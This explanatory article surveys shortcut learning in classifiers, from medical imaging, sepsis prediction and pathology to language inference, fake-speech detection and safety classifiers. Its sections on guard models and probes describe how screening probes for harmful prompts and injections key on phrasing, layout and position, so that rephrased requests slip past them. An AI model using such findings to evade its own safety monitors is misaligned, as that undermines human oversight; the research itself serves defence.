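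The hospitals also differed in ways that Zech and colleagues could not fully separate. Most Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The program that produced the Mount Sinai labels also counted an X-ray as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. These differences could explain part of the original drop, but they can't easily explain the trend in the table, because the sources and labelling methods were the same in all five sets.

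Using data from a single hospital does not necessarily prevent shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100 percent accuracy. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent) than in the emergency department (32.8 percent), so a network could use the make of scanner to help predict it.

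### COVID-19 images from separate collections

At Mount Sinai and the NIH, the hospital was a strong but imperfect clue to the label. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups built datasets in which the source matched the label perfectly, by taking X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, often older, collection. Any consistent difference between the collections separated the classes without error, which corresponds to r = 1 in Li's model.

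DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images, taken from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 NIH X-rays from patients without COVID-19. Their second combined two collections from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on each dataset had AUCs of about 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset and between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the networks lost about half or somewhat more of their advantage over guessing.

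DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish dataset to be safer, because all its images came from one region and one research team published both collections. But the images without COVID-19 came from a single hospital, those with COVID-19 came from several, and the two collections covered different periods. These differences may have provided a shortcut.

They also tested two other explanations for the drop. The first was that complex networks are especially prone to learning shortcuts, but a smaller network and a logistic regression had the same problem. The second was that the label meant different things in the two datasets, since published images probably show clearer signs of disease than X-rays of patients who merely tested positive. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

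To find out what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. Swapping the left-right markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million in the uninfected patient and divided them by almost 300 in the infected patient. For each change, at most four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures are for individual images, so they show that the networks could respond strongly to such cues but not how much the cues mattered on average.

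The networks may also have used genuine signs of disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained image generators to make X-rays of one class look like the other, the generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs as well as the markers and image borders. The researchers concluded that genuine signs accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. They count cues such as the patient's sex as shortcuts even when those cues still work at another hospital.

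These systems probably had little effect on patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

Better data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks built to detect specific shortcuts in COVID-19 datasets. An image's sharpness and contrast predicted its label in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This result applies only to the shortcuts the networks were designed to find.

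### Ink on the skin

Medical data also contain traces of what doctors do when they suspect an illness. For example, surgeons often mark a suspicious lesion with violet ink before removing it. If melanomas in the training images have these marks more often than harmless moles do, a classifier can learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer.

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested this on a network approved as a medical device for the European market. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas before and after marking the skin beside them. They then cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink. The reported rates correspond to these counts:

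| Images | Benign moles flagged as melanoma | Melanomas detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 17 of 107 | 22 of 23 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 58 of 107 | 23 of 23 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 3 of 107 | 23 of 23 | 0.993 |

Because the lesions were the same each time, the ink most likely caused the extra false alarms. The AUC fell much less than the number of false alarms rose, because the ink pushed the melanoma scores of many benign moles over the threshold but most melanomas still scored higher. A developer who looked only at the AUC could have underestimated how many healthy patients the device would flag.

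The researchers suggest that the network learned this association from marked melanomas in the training data, but they did not test this. The cropped images also gave better results than the unmarked ones, so something else around the lesions may have caused errors. The researchers recommend keeping ink out of pictures intended for such a classifier.

### Doctors' suspicion in hospital records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the US medical records company Epic, uses patients' electronic records to calculate their risk of sepsis. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

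*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, substantially lower than Epic had reported. A later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026), reports that the model detected 33 percent of sepsis cases and that 12 percent of its positive predictions were correct. Singh, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the company had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

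A low AUC doesn't show why a model fails. Sepsis may simply be harder to recognise in some patients. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which Epic's model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

The timing of the predictions is more specific evidence of a shortcut. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture or start antibiotics before the patient meets the formal criteria. Both actions appear in the record, and the first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor. An alert after that point may count as an early prediction even though the doctor already suspects sepsis.

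Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used about 77,000 hospital stays to test whether Epic's sepsis model worked before clinicians had recognised the illness. The AUC was 0.62 when they included all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* gives 53 percent for predictions made before a blood culture order.

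Some drop is expected, because patients show fewer signs of illness earlier on, but an AUC of 0.47 leaves no useful signal when an alert would help most. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment. In a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said the team suspected that some of the model's health data encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally. Epic replied that organisations using the model in other workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes.

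Unlike a scanner mark, this cue may keep working at a new hospital, since doctors everywhere order tests for patients they are worried about. It is still a shortcut for an early-warning system, which should alert doctors before they suspect sepsis, when they may not have ordered the tests yet.

Similarly, Zech and colleagues note that a network meant to detect collapsed lungs may instead learn to recognise the chest drains used to treat them.

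In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The researchers also counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis). The new version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90, so it seems to depend much less on these orders.

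It still produced many false alarms. At a threshold where it detected 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, depending on the health system.

The evaluation also could not completely separate sepsis from doctors' decisions. Its definition of sepsis required both a culture and antibiotics, so it missed patients whom doctors never treated for an infection. The new model was already sending alerts during the study, which could have led doctors to order the tests and drugs that later counted as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals introduced the model, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

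Epic reported that, as of August 2025, 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that external evaluations of the original found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital therefore can't rely on a single published figure, especially one that includes predictions made after doctors had begun treatment.

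### Medical centres in microscope slides

Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has stained to make the cells visible. Laboratories use different dyes, procedures and scanners, which leave a recognisable signature in the images. Much of the field now builds on shared foundation models, which are large networks trained on many slides without a particular diagnosis as the goal. A foundation model converts a small piece of a slide, called a patch, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers then train small classifiers on the embeddings, and all of those classifiers can inherit the laboratory signatures.

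de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten publicly available foundation models. They used 2,000 patches covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours, and calculated a Robustness Index:

Robustness Index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same medical centre.

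Both counts are totals over all patches, and a neighbour with the same cancer type and the same centre adds to both. If patches had on average 20 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre, the index would be 0.5. A value above 1 means similarity depends more on the cancer type than on the centre.

Virchow2 was the only model with an index above 1, at 1.2. Its predecessor, Virchow, scored 0.93. Newer versions were not always better. Phikon scored 0.84, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Kömen and colleagues later extended this work to 20 models in a benchmark called PathoROB and found robustness deficits in all of them.

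The index measures the balance between information about cancer type and information about centre, not the amount of either. In de Jong's dataset, two patches chosen at random share a cancer type as often as they share a centre, about 21 percent of the time, so embeddings that carried no information would score about 1. Embeddings that score above 1 can still carry the centre's signature. A logistic regression could identify the centre from Virchow2's embeddings with 95.7 percent accuracy.

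Across the ten models, centre prediction was 93.2 to 99.3 percent accurate. Cancer type prediction was much less accurate, at 68.9 to 83.0 percent, although some patches may not contain enough tissue detail to identify the cancer. Phikon-v2 had the highest accuracy on both tasks. De Jong and colleagues therefore question whether good results on cancer types partly depend on recognising the centre, and whether those results would hold at new centres.

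Information about the centre is harmless if the final classifier ignores it, so de Jong and colleagues tested whether it affected diagnoses. They used a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours, and looked at cases where it confused breast and colon cancer, both of which had samples from all five centres. If the centre made no difference, about 20 percent of the neighbours responsible for a wrong label would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, over 95 percent of the closest of these neighbours did. The other models all exceeded 20 percent too, by varying amounts.

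The centre signature also appears to have affected the predictions of a logistic regression, although such a model could in principle give no weight to the parts of an embedding that encode the centre. It tended to misclassify the same patches that the neighbour-based classifier got wrong because of their centre. De Jong and colleagues doubt that developers can fully remove the signature afterwards, because patients differ between centres and some medically relevant information will be correlated with it. Other researchers have tried fine-tuning models for robustness.

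### One tumour property in place of another

A shortcut can also be a real property of the tumour, unlike a staining signature, which has nothing to do with the biology of cancer. Many research groups have trained classifiers to predict gene mutations and other molecular biomarkers from stained slides, hoping to avoid slower and more expensive laboratory tests. In a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Dawood and colleagues evaluated leading methods on samples from more than 8,000 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* (2026) describes the results.

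One of the biomarkers was a mutation in the gene BRAF. It often occurs with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. A classifier can therefore learn to recognise tissue changes that accompany MSI and predict a BRAF mutation whenever it finds them.

Suppose 20 of 100 tumours have MSI, and 14 of those 20 also have a BRAF mutation. Of the other 80, only 4 have the mutation. A classifier that detects MSI perfectly and knows nothing else about BRAF would get these results:

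| Tumours | With BRAF mutation | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 18 | 90% | 0.85 |
| 20 with MSI | 14 | 70% | 0.5 |
| 80 without MSI | 4 | 95% | 0.5 |

Within each group, the classifier labels every tumour the same way, even though its overall results look good. Its accuracy in the last row is 95 percent only because the mutation is so rare there. Stratification, which means testing within groups that share the suspected cue, therefore reveals a dependence that the overall figures don't show.

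Dawood and colleagues found that the classifiers' accuracy fell substantially within such groups, for example when they tested only tumours with MSI or only high-grade breast cancers. A tumour's grade describes how abnormal its cells look under a microscope. We would expect this fall if the classifiers had relied on MSI or grade to predict other biomarkers.

MSI is a shortcut here because the label refers to BRAF, and one can occur without the other. The classifier will tend to be wrong for patients who have only one of them. Doctors use biomarkers to choose treatments, so these patients could receive an unsuitable drug. For a classifier meant to detect MSI itself, the same tissue changes would be the core feature.

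Some classifiers also added little to what pathologists already knew from tumour grade. According to the University of Warwick, the models scored just over 80 percent for certain biomarkers, while a prediction from grade alone scored around 75 percent. An advantage of about five percentage points may still be useful, but it is much less impressive than the 80 percent score looks on its own.

The researchers argue that these models could help with research, selecting drug candidates, and clinical screening or triage, but should not replace molecular tests until evaluations become more rigorous. A shortcut does less harm in triage than in a final diagnosis because the classifier only decides which samples to test first. A laboratory test can still correct its mistakes, as long as the samples it ranks low are eventually tested too.

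## How do wording and formatting mislead text classifiers?

A text's vocabulary, sentence structure and layout can serve as shortcuts. Researchers documented an early example in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

### Word overlap in place of inference

In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. If the premise implies the hypothesis, the correct label is "entailment". For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A classifier can get this pair right by predicting entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This rule fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but reverses who paid whom.

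*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test of whether classifiers use this rule or two narrower versions of it. The subsequence rule predicts entailment when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "the actor danced" in "The doctor near the actor danced". The constituent rule also requires that stretch to be a complete grammatical unit, such as "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran". HANS contains 30,000 template-generated pairs, and each rule gives the right answer for half of its pairs.

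The researchers trained four research models on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. The best of them, BERT, scored 84 percent on the ordinary MNLI test set. Its accuracy on HANS depended almost entirely on whether the rule happened to be right:

| Rule that the pairs test | Pairs where the rule is right | Pairs where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 95% | 16% |
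| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

BERT predicted entailment nearly every time, so its average accuracy of about 55 percent over all six groups did not come from guessing. A model that guessed would score about 50 percent in every group, but BERT got none of the pairs right when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object of the premise.

The sentences in HANS are somewhat difficult for people too. On a sample of them, crowd workers averaged 76 percent accuracy and linguists 97 percent. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75 percent) or not (77 percent), so they probably weren't using the shortcut rules.

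Training on MNLI does little to penalize the word overlap rule, which predicts entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. Among the training pairs that meet this condition, 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not, so the rule is right on 89 percent of them. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise only, and a second crude rule could classify those correctly.

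When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to BERT's training data, its accuracy on HANS rose to 100 percent. Its accuracy on the MNLI test set rose only from 84.1 to 84.4 percent, so someone who saw only that score could hardly have told the two versions apart.

The perfect score partly reflects familiarity with the templates. In another experiment, the researchers left some sentence types out of the training data, including passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, but kept passive sentences that don't. BERT then got every entailed passive wrong. It had apparently learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means "no entailment".

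### Guard models and probes

Similar problems affect the classifiers that screen what people send to language models. A guard model is a separate model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A probe is a small classifier trained on a larger model's internal activations, the numbers that model computes as it processes text. The larger model computes these anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Probes are already in commercial use. Anthropic, for example, uses them to check what its models read from tools such as email and web search, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026).

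Like a classifier that reads text directly, a probe trained on a larger model's activations can learn shortcuts. The activations encode the text's wording and format as well as its meaning, and the probe can use wording or format instead of meaning.

### Probes that recognise a dataset

Wang and colleagues tested this with research probes on seven open language models. They trained each probe on one dataset of harmless prompts and one of malicious prompts. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98 percent. They then tried prompts from three other datasets: Dolly, which is harmless, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which are malicious. The harmless training prompts in these rows came from a dataset called Alpaca:

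| Language model | Malicious training set | Same datasets, accuracy | Dolly, labelled harmless | HarmBench, detected | AdvBench, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Gemma-3-27b | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

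The probes missed most malicious prompts from unfamiliar datasets, and using larger language models did not help. Accuracy on Dolly fell less, by 4 to 21 percentage points across all the combinations, but Dolly contains only harmless prompts, so a probe that labelled everything harmless would have scored 100 percent.

Simple word statistics separated the original datasets nearly as well as the probes did. Wang and colleagues trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often words and short word sequences appear in each class. Their accuracy ranged from 84 to 100 percent and was usually above 95 percent. This shows that a classifier could do well on these data without understanding the requests, though it doesn't prove that the probes used the same words.

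To test the probes more directly, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The rewritten prompts should have been classified as harmless, but the probes' accuracy on them was only 8 to 37 percent. The probe for Gemma-3-4b was 24.4 percent accurate on the rewritten AdvBench prompts, so it still flagged about three-quarters of them as malicious.

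The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase the innocent versions. Accuracy on the paraphrased texts recovered to between 82.7 and 100 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", meaning the structure and phrasing typical of the malicious datasets.

Part of this recovery may instead have occurred because paraphrasing with GPT-4o made the texts resemble the probes' harmless examples, which were Alpaca prompts written by an earlier OpenAI model. Some of the word substitutions also produced odd sentences, because the instructions asked for similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". In either case, the probes were responding to form, since the requests were harmless both before and after the paraphrase.

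The probes also responded to individual words. They flagged 40 to 80 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set of questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

Changing the design of the probe made little difference. Probes on the first, middle and last layers of the language models all detected fewer than half of the AdvBench prompts when trained on other data. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as poorly on the rewritten prompts as the original method, a support vector machine.

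### What the training data allowed

These experiments show what probes learn when each training set combines one harmless source with one malicious source. The source matched the label perfectly, as in the early COVID-19 datasets, so the training data did not favor a probe that detects harmfulness over one that detects phrasing.

The filter that Fomin trained on many datasets at once still ranked most prompts from unseen datasets correctly, so the results don't show that probes in general can't detect harmful requests.

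It is also hard to tell from accuracy alone how much performance the probes had lost. Accuracy depends on the threshold, and a new dataset can shift all the scores up or down without changing their order. Suppose all the scores in the earlier ten-prompt example were halved. The highest-scoring attack would score 0.475, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would detect no attacks. The AUC would still be 0.875, and the developer could fix the problem by halving the threshold. But if the new data mix up the order of the scores, no threshold will restore the original performance.

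Wang and colleagues report no AUC for the unseen datasets, but their results suggest that the probe also became worse at ranking malicious prompts above harmless ones. In 9 of the 14 combinations of language model and training set, it flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly prompts than of malicious HarmBench prompts. With Llama-3.1-70B and ForbiddenQuestions as the training set, it flagged 5.4 percent of Dolly prompts and 0.5 percent of HarmBench prompts. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks, but in these cases most of the prompts flagged first would be harmless.

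### A moved threshold and a lost ranking

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, measured the two effects separately. The main test set was 70 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic. For example, one might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand.

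The probes were trained on activations from five open language models, using 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca. Each probe scored a request by how far the model's activations lay along the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. Schwarz set the threshold to catch about 95 percent of a separate sample of AdvBench prompts and then kept it fixed.

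On broad data, the probes' AUC was between 0.996 and 0.999. On the matched pairs it fell to between 0.701 and 0.860, so the probes were much worse at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones. At the old threshold, they still caught 66 to 70 of the 70 harmful requests, but they also blocked 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless ones. Schwarz then chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, which helped, but the average of the two error rates was still 23 to 33 percent.

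The harmful request scored higher than the harmless one in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model. The AUC can still be much lower because the topic affects both scores in a pair. For example, suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 8 in a pair about malware, and 6 and 5 in a pair about shoplifting. Both pairs are in the right order, but a threshold low enough to catch the harmful shoplifting request also blocks the harmless malware request.

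Other types of probe made the opposite mistake. Schwarz trained logistic regression and two kinds of nonlinear classifier on the same data and set their thresholds in the same way. These probes blocked at most 21 percent of the harmless requests in the matched pairs but missed between 33 and 80 percent of the harmful ones. The logistic regressions nevertheless ranked the requests somewhat better than the original probes did. A probe can therefore have a very low detection rate, like those in Wang's table, and still contain useful information.

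Schwarz's original probes also flagged at most 3 of 250 harmless XSTest prompts (1.2 percent), compared with the 40 to 80 percent that Wang and colleagues found. A developer who tested only for alarming vocabulary would have missed the problem with harmless requests on the same topic.

Training on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests removed most of the errors. Probes on three of the models then reached an AUC of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs they had not seen, which suggests that the earlier failures came from the training data rather than missing information in the activations. But a classifier based only on word counts also reached an AUC of 0.955 when trained on these pairs. The language models that wrote the pairs may have used different words for harmful and harmless requests, so even these probes may partly rely on vocabulary.

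### Position and layout in agent conversations

An agent is a language model that uses tools on someone's behalf. It may read an email or web page that contains an attacker's instructions, which is called an indirect prompt injection. Kale and Vishwanath studied probes that check for injections each time the agent has read something. They ran six open models in AgentDojo, a simulation of banking, office, messaging and travel applications.

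In the usual test, the positive examples are the moments just after an agent reads an injection, and the negative examples are the other moments in the same attacked conversations. The two groups therefore also differ in where they fall in the conversation and in how much text the agent has just read. A logistic regression given only seven numbers about position and length had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it was trained on, only slightly below the probes' scores.

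For a fairer comparison, the researchers paired each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in a conversation without the injection. They also made look-alikes, which are harmless notices with the same layout as an attack. In familiar applications and at the default threshold, probes trained in the standard way flagged a median of 80 percent of the clean twins and 98 percent of the look-alikes.

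The probes had also learned something about the injections themselves, since they ranked attacks above their clean twins with a median AUC of 0.87. Adding clean twins and look-alikes to the training data raised this to 0.98 and cut the false alarm rates to 17 and 11 percent. All these probes scored almost 1 on the usual test, so it could not have shown the improvement.

In unfamiliar applications, the new probes still raised few false alarms, but at the default threshold they detected only 58 percent of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95 percent for the standard probes. Their results in familiar applications may be inflated, because AgentDojo reuses the attacker's account or email address within an application, and a probe could learn to recognise it.

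### Asking the language model itself

A developer can also use a language model as a classifier by describing the categories in a prompt and asking for a label. Wang and colleagues asked three of the models they studied whether prompts were safe. The models correctly classified 96.5 to 100 percent of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, even though probes on the same models had failed on some of these datasets. The models evidently had information about harmfulness that the probes did not use. The researchers do not report how well the models classified the rewritten prompts or XSTest, so the models may have relied on some of the same cues as the probes.

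Asking a model to classify a prompt can also improve a probe that reads the model's activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction to do this before running the probe. On datasets left out of training, the instruction raised average AUC by 3.8 percentage points for a Llama model, 3.2 for a Gemma model and 0.6 for a Qwen model that already did very well. For Llama and Gemma, asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped almost as much as naming the classes "malicious" and "benign". The gain therefore seems to come mainly from the request to classify, and the researchers do not claim that the probe now detects harmfulness itself.

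With a prompted classifier, the developer's prompt is another source of error. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested models, most of them now several years old, on 53 tasks. They varied only details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a field's name and its content. For example, one version might have "Passage:" before the text and another "PASSAGE" followed by a line break. They defined the spread as the best format's accuracy minus the worst's.

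With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so changing the format could reverse which of two models scored higher.

When the same template surrounds every input, it can't help predict the label, so sensitivity to the template is not strictly a shortcut. It can still mislead a developer who measures accuracy with one template and then changes it, or who compares two models using a template that happens to favour one of them. The formatting of the inputs themselves can vary with the label, so a classifier can use it as a shortcut.

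### How much of the sensitivity is real?

Some of the large spreads come from poor instructions. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, note that many earlier experiments did not tell the model what to do or which labels to choose from. They compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the labels. On multiple-choice questions, the spread was 20 to 30 percent with the minimal prompts and 2 to 3 percent with clear instructions. Clear instructions helped less consistently when models sorted reviews or news articles, and sometimes lowered the accuracy of models not trained to follow instructions. Adding a few solved examples gave the most reliable improvement.

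Other failures occur because a program can't read the model's answer. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) tested four older models with five prompt layouts. Phi-4's accuracy differed by an average of 76 percentage points between the best and worst layouts. When the prompt asked for JSON, Phi-4 usually put extra formatting marks around its answer. The scoring program could read only 2.8 percent of these answers and counted the rest as wrong. Accuracy for Qwen-2.5-72B, which nearly always followed the requested format, differed by only 2.4 points. An unreadable answer is still a failure in a working system, but the developer can fix it without changing how the model classifies the text.

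Newer models are less sensitive to layout, but they still make more mistakes when the input itself is untidy. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered multiple-choice questions without changing the correct answer. They took the most harmful change of each type and averaged the loss over six sets of questions:

| Model | Typos and spacing within the text | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
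|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 points | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 points | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Extra characters around the prompt lowered the small Llama model's score by over 20 points, but lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than 2. Typos and irregular spacing affected all three models much more equally. The table probably overstates the typical effect because it includes only the worst change of each type. GPT-5 might also have done better with more reasoning.

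A narrower test of more recent models found that answer format had almost no effect. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6-Luna judged 40 flawed mechanical designs, with two models judging each design. When given a reference sheet, they rejected the design in 79 of 80 judgements in one answer format and all 80 in the other. Because the models were almost always right, a better format could hardly have improved the results, and the test is weak evidence about harder judgements.

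### Stable accuracy with changing labels

The wording of a prompt can change which mistakes a model makes, even when it hardly affects accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models judge whether answers to 600 questions were correct. Prompt design rarely changed the models' accuracy, but detailed prompts reduced their leniency by 28.9 percentage points. A judge can become stricter at the same accuracy if it wrongly accepts fewer answers and wrongly rejects more. A filter that changed in this way would miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, much as if its threshold had been moved.

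The trade-off between detecting attacks and avoiding false positives can be large. Fomin found that one language model judge, tested with four versions of its prompt, detected between 11 and 93 percent of indirect injections, with false positive rates between 1.4 and 18.9 percent. A developer who reports only one version's detection rate could make the same model look almost useless or very good.

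A model's individual labels can also change while its total score stays the same. The flip rate measures this as the share of inputs whose label changes after an edit that should not matter. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026), replacing the label format with ordinary words raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, but it also raised the flip rate under label reordering by 59.5 points. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) also found that prompts with about the same accuracy on a medical task had very different flip rates.

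Some flips would happen without the edit. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 choose the better of two answers to each of 500 prompts. Repeating the test with identical instructions changed the outcome for 21.2 percent of the prompts, even though the model was set to minimise randomness. The total score moved by only about one point. When Yorke removed the request for reasoning and several other instructions, the share of prompts with changed outcomes was 28.2 percentage points above the average for unchanged reruns, and the total score fell by 4.09 points. Without the reruns, the ordinary variation would have looked like an effect of the new instructions.

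## What shortcuts have been found in security systems and fake-media detectors?

Like the early COVID-19 datasets, security datasets often take their positive and negative examples from different places, so a classifier can use signs of origin to predict the label. For example, malware may come from one app store and harmless apps from another. Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* that this can happen by accident. Better data can be hard to get. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) note in *AI/ML for Network Security* that companies rarely share recordings of real network traffic, for privacy and commercial reasons, so public datasets often come from simulations or small test networks.

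Shortcuts are harder to identify in fake-media detection because the label itself describes origin. A recording is fake if a machine produced the speech, so traces of the machine are legitimate evidence. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, therefore separate the traces that speech synthesis leaves in the sound from incidental choices, such as how much silence surrounds the words. The synthesis traces are the core feature, while the amount of silence is a shortcut because another producer of fake speech could choose differently.

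Nearly all the systems in this section are research models. The main exception is commercial software that checks whether students wrote their own essays.

### Silence in fake speech

Many researchers train and compare fake-speech detectors on the 2019 dataset from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges for such detectors. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that genuine recordings in this dataset usually had longer silences at the start and end. Speech synthesis programs tend to omit these silences because their developers trim them from the training recordings.

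To test how well this difference could reveal fakes, the researchers trained a small network on only the length of the silence before the first word. They measured its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector rejects genuine recordings at the same rate as it accepts fake ones. Guessing gives 50 percent, while the network reached 15.1 percent without any information about the speech.

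Full detectors also seemed to depend on silence. One network had an equal error rate of 7.35 percent on the ordinary test recordings and 35.32 percent after the researchers trimmed the silence from all of them. The error rate of RawNet2, an official comparison model for the 2021 challenge, rose from 3.6 to 15.5 percent when the researchers trained it on recordings without silence.

Length may not be the only cause of these increases, because trimming silence also removes some legitimate evidence. Silence in a real recording contains faint background and microphone noise, which a synthesis program may not imitate well. But the small network could only have used length. Giving the larger networks the length as an extra input did not improve them, and Müller and colleagues presume that these networks could already extract it from the audio.

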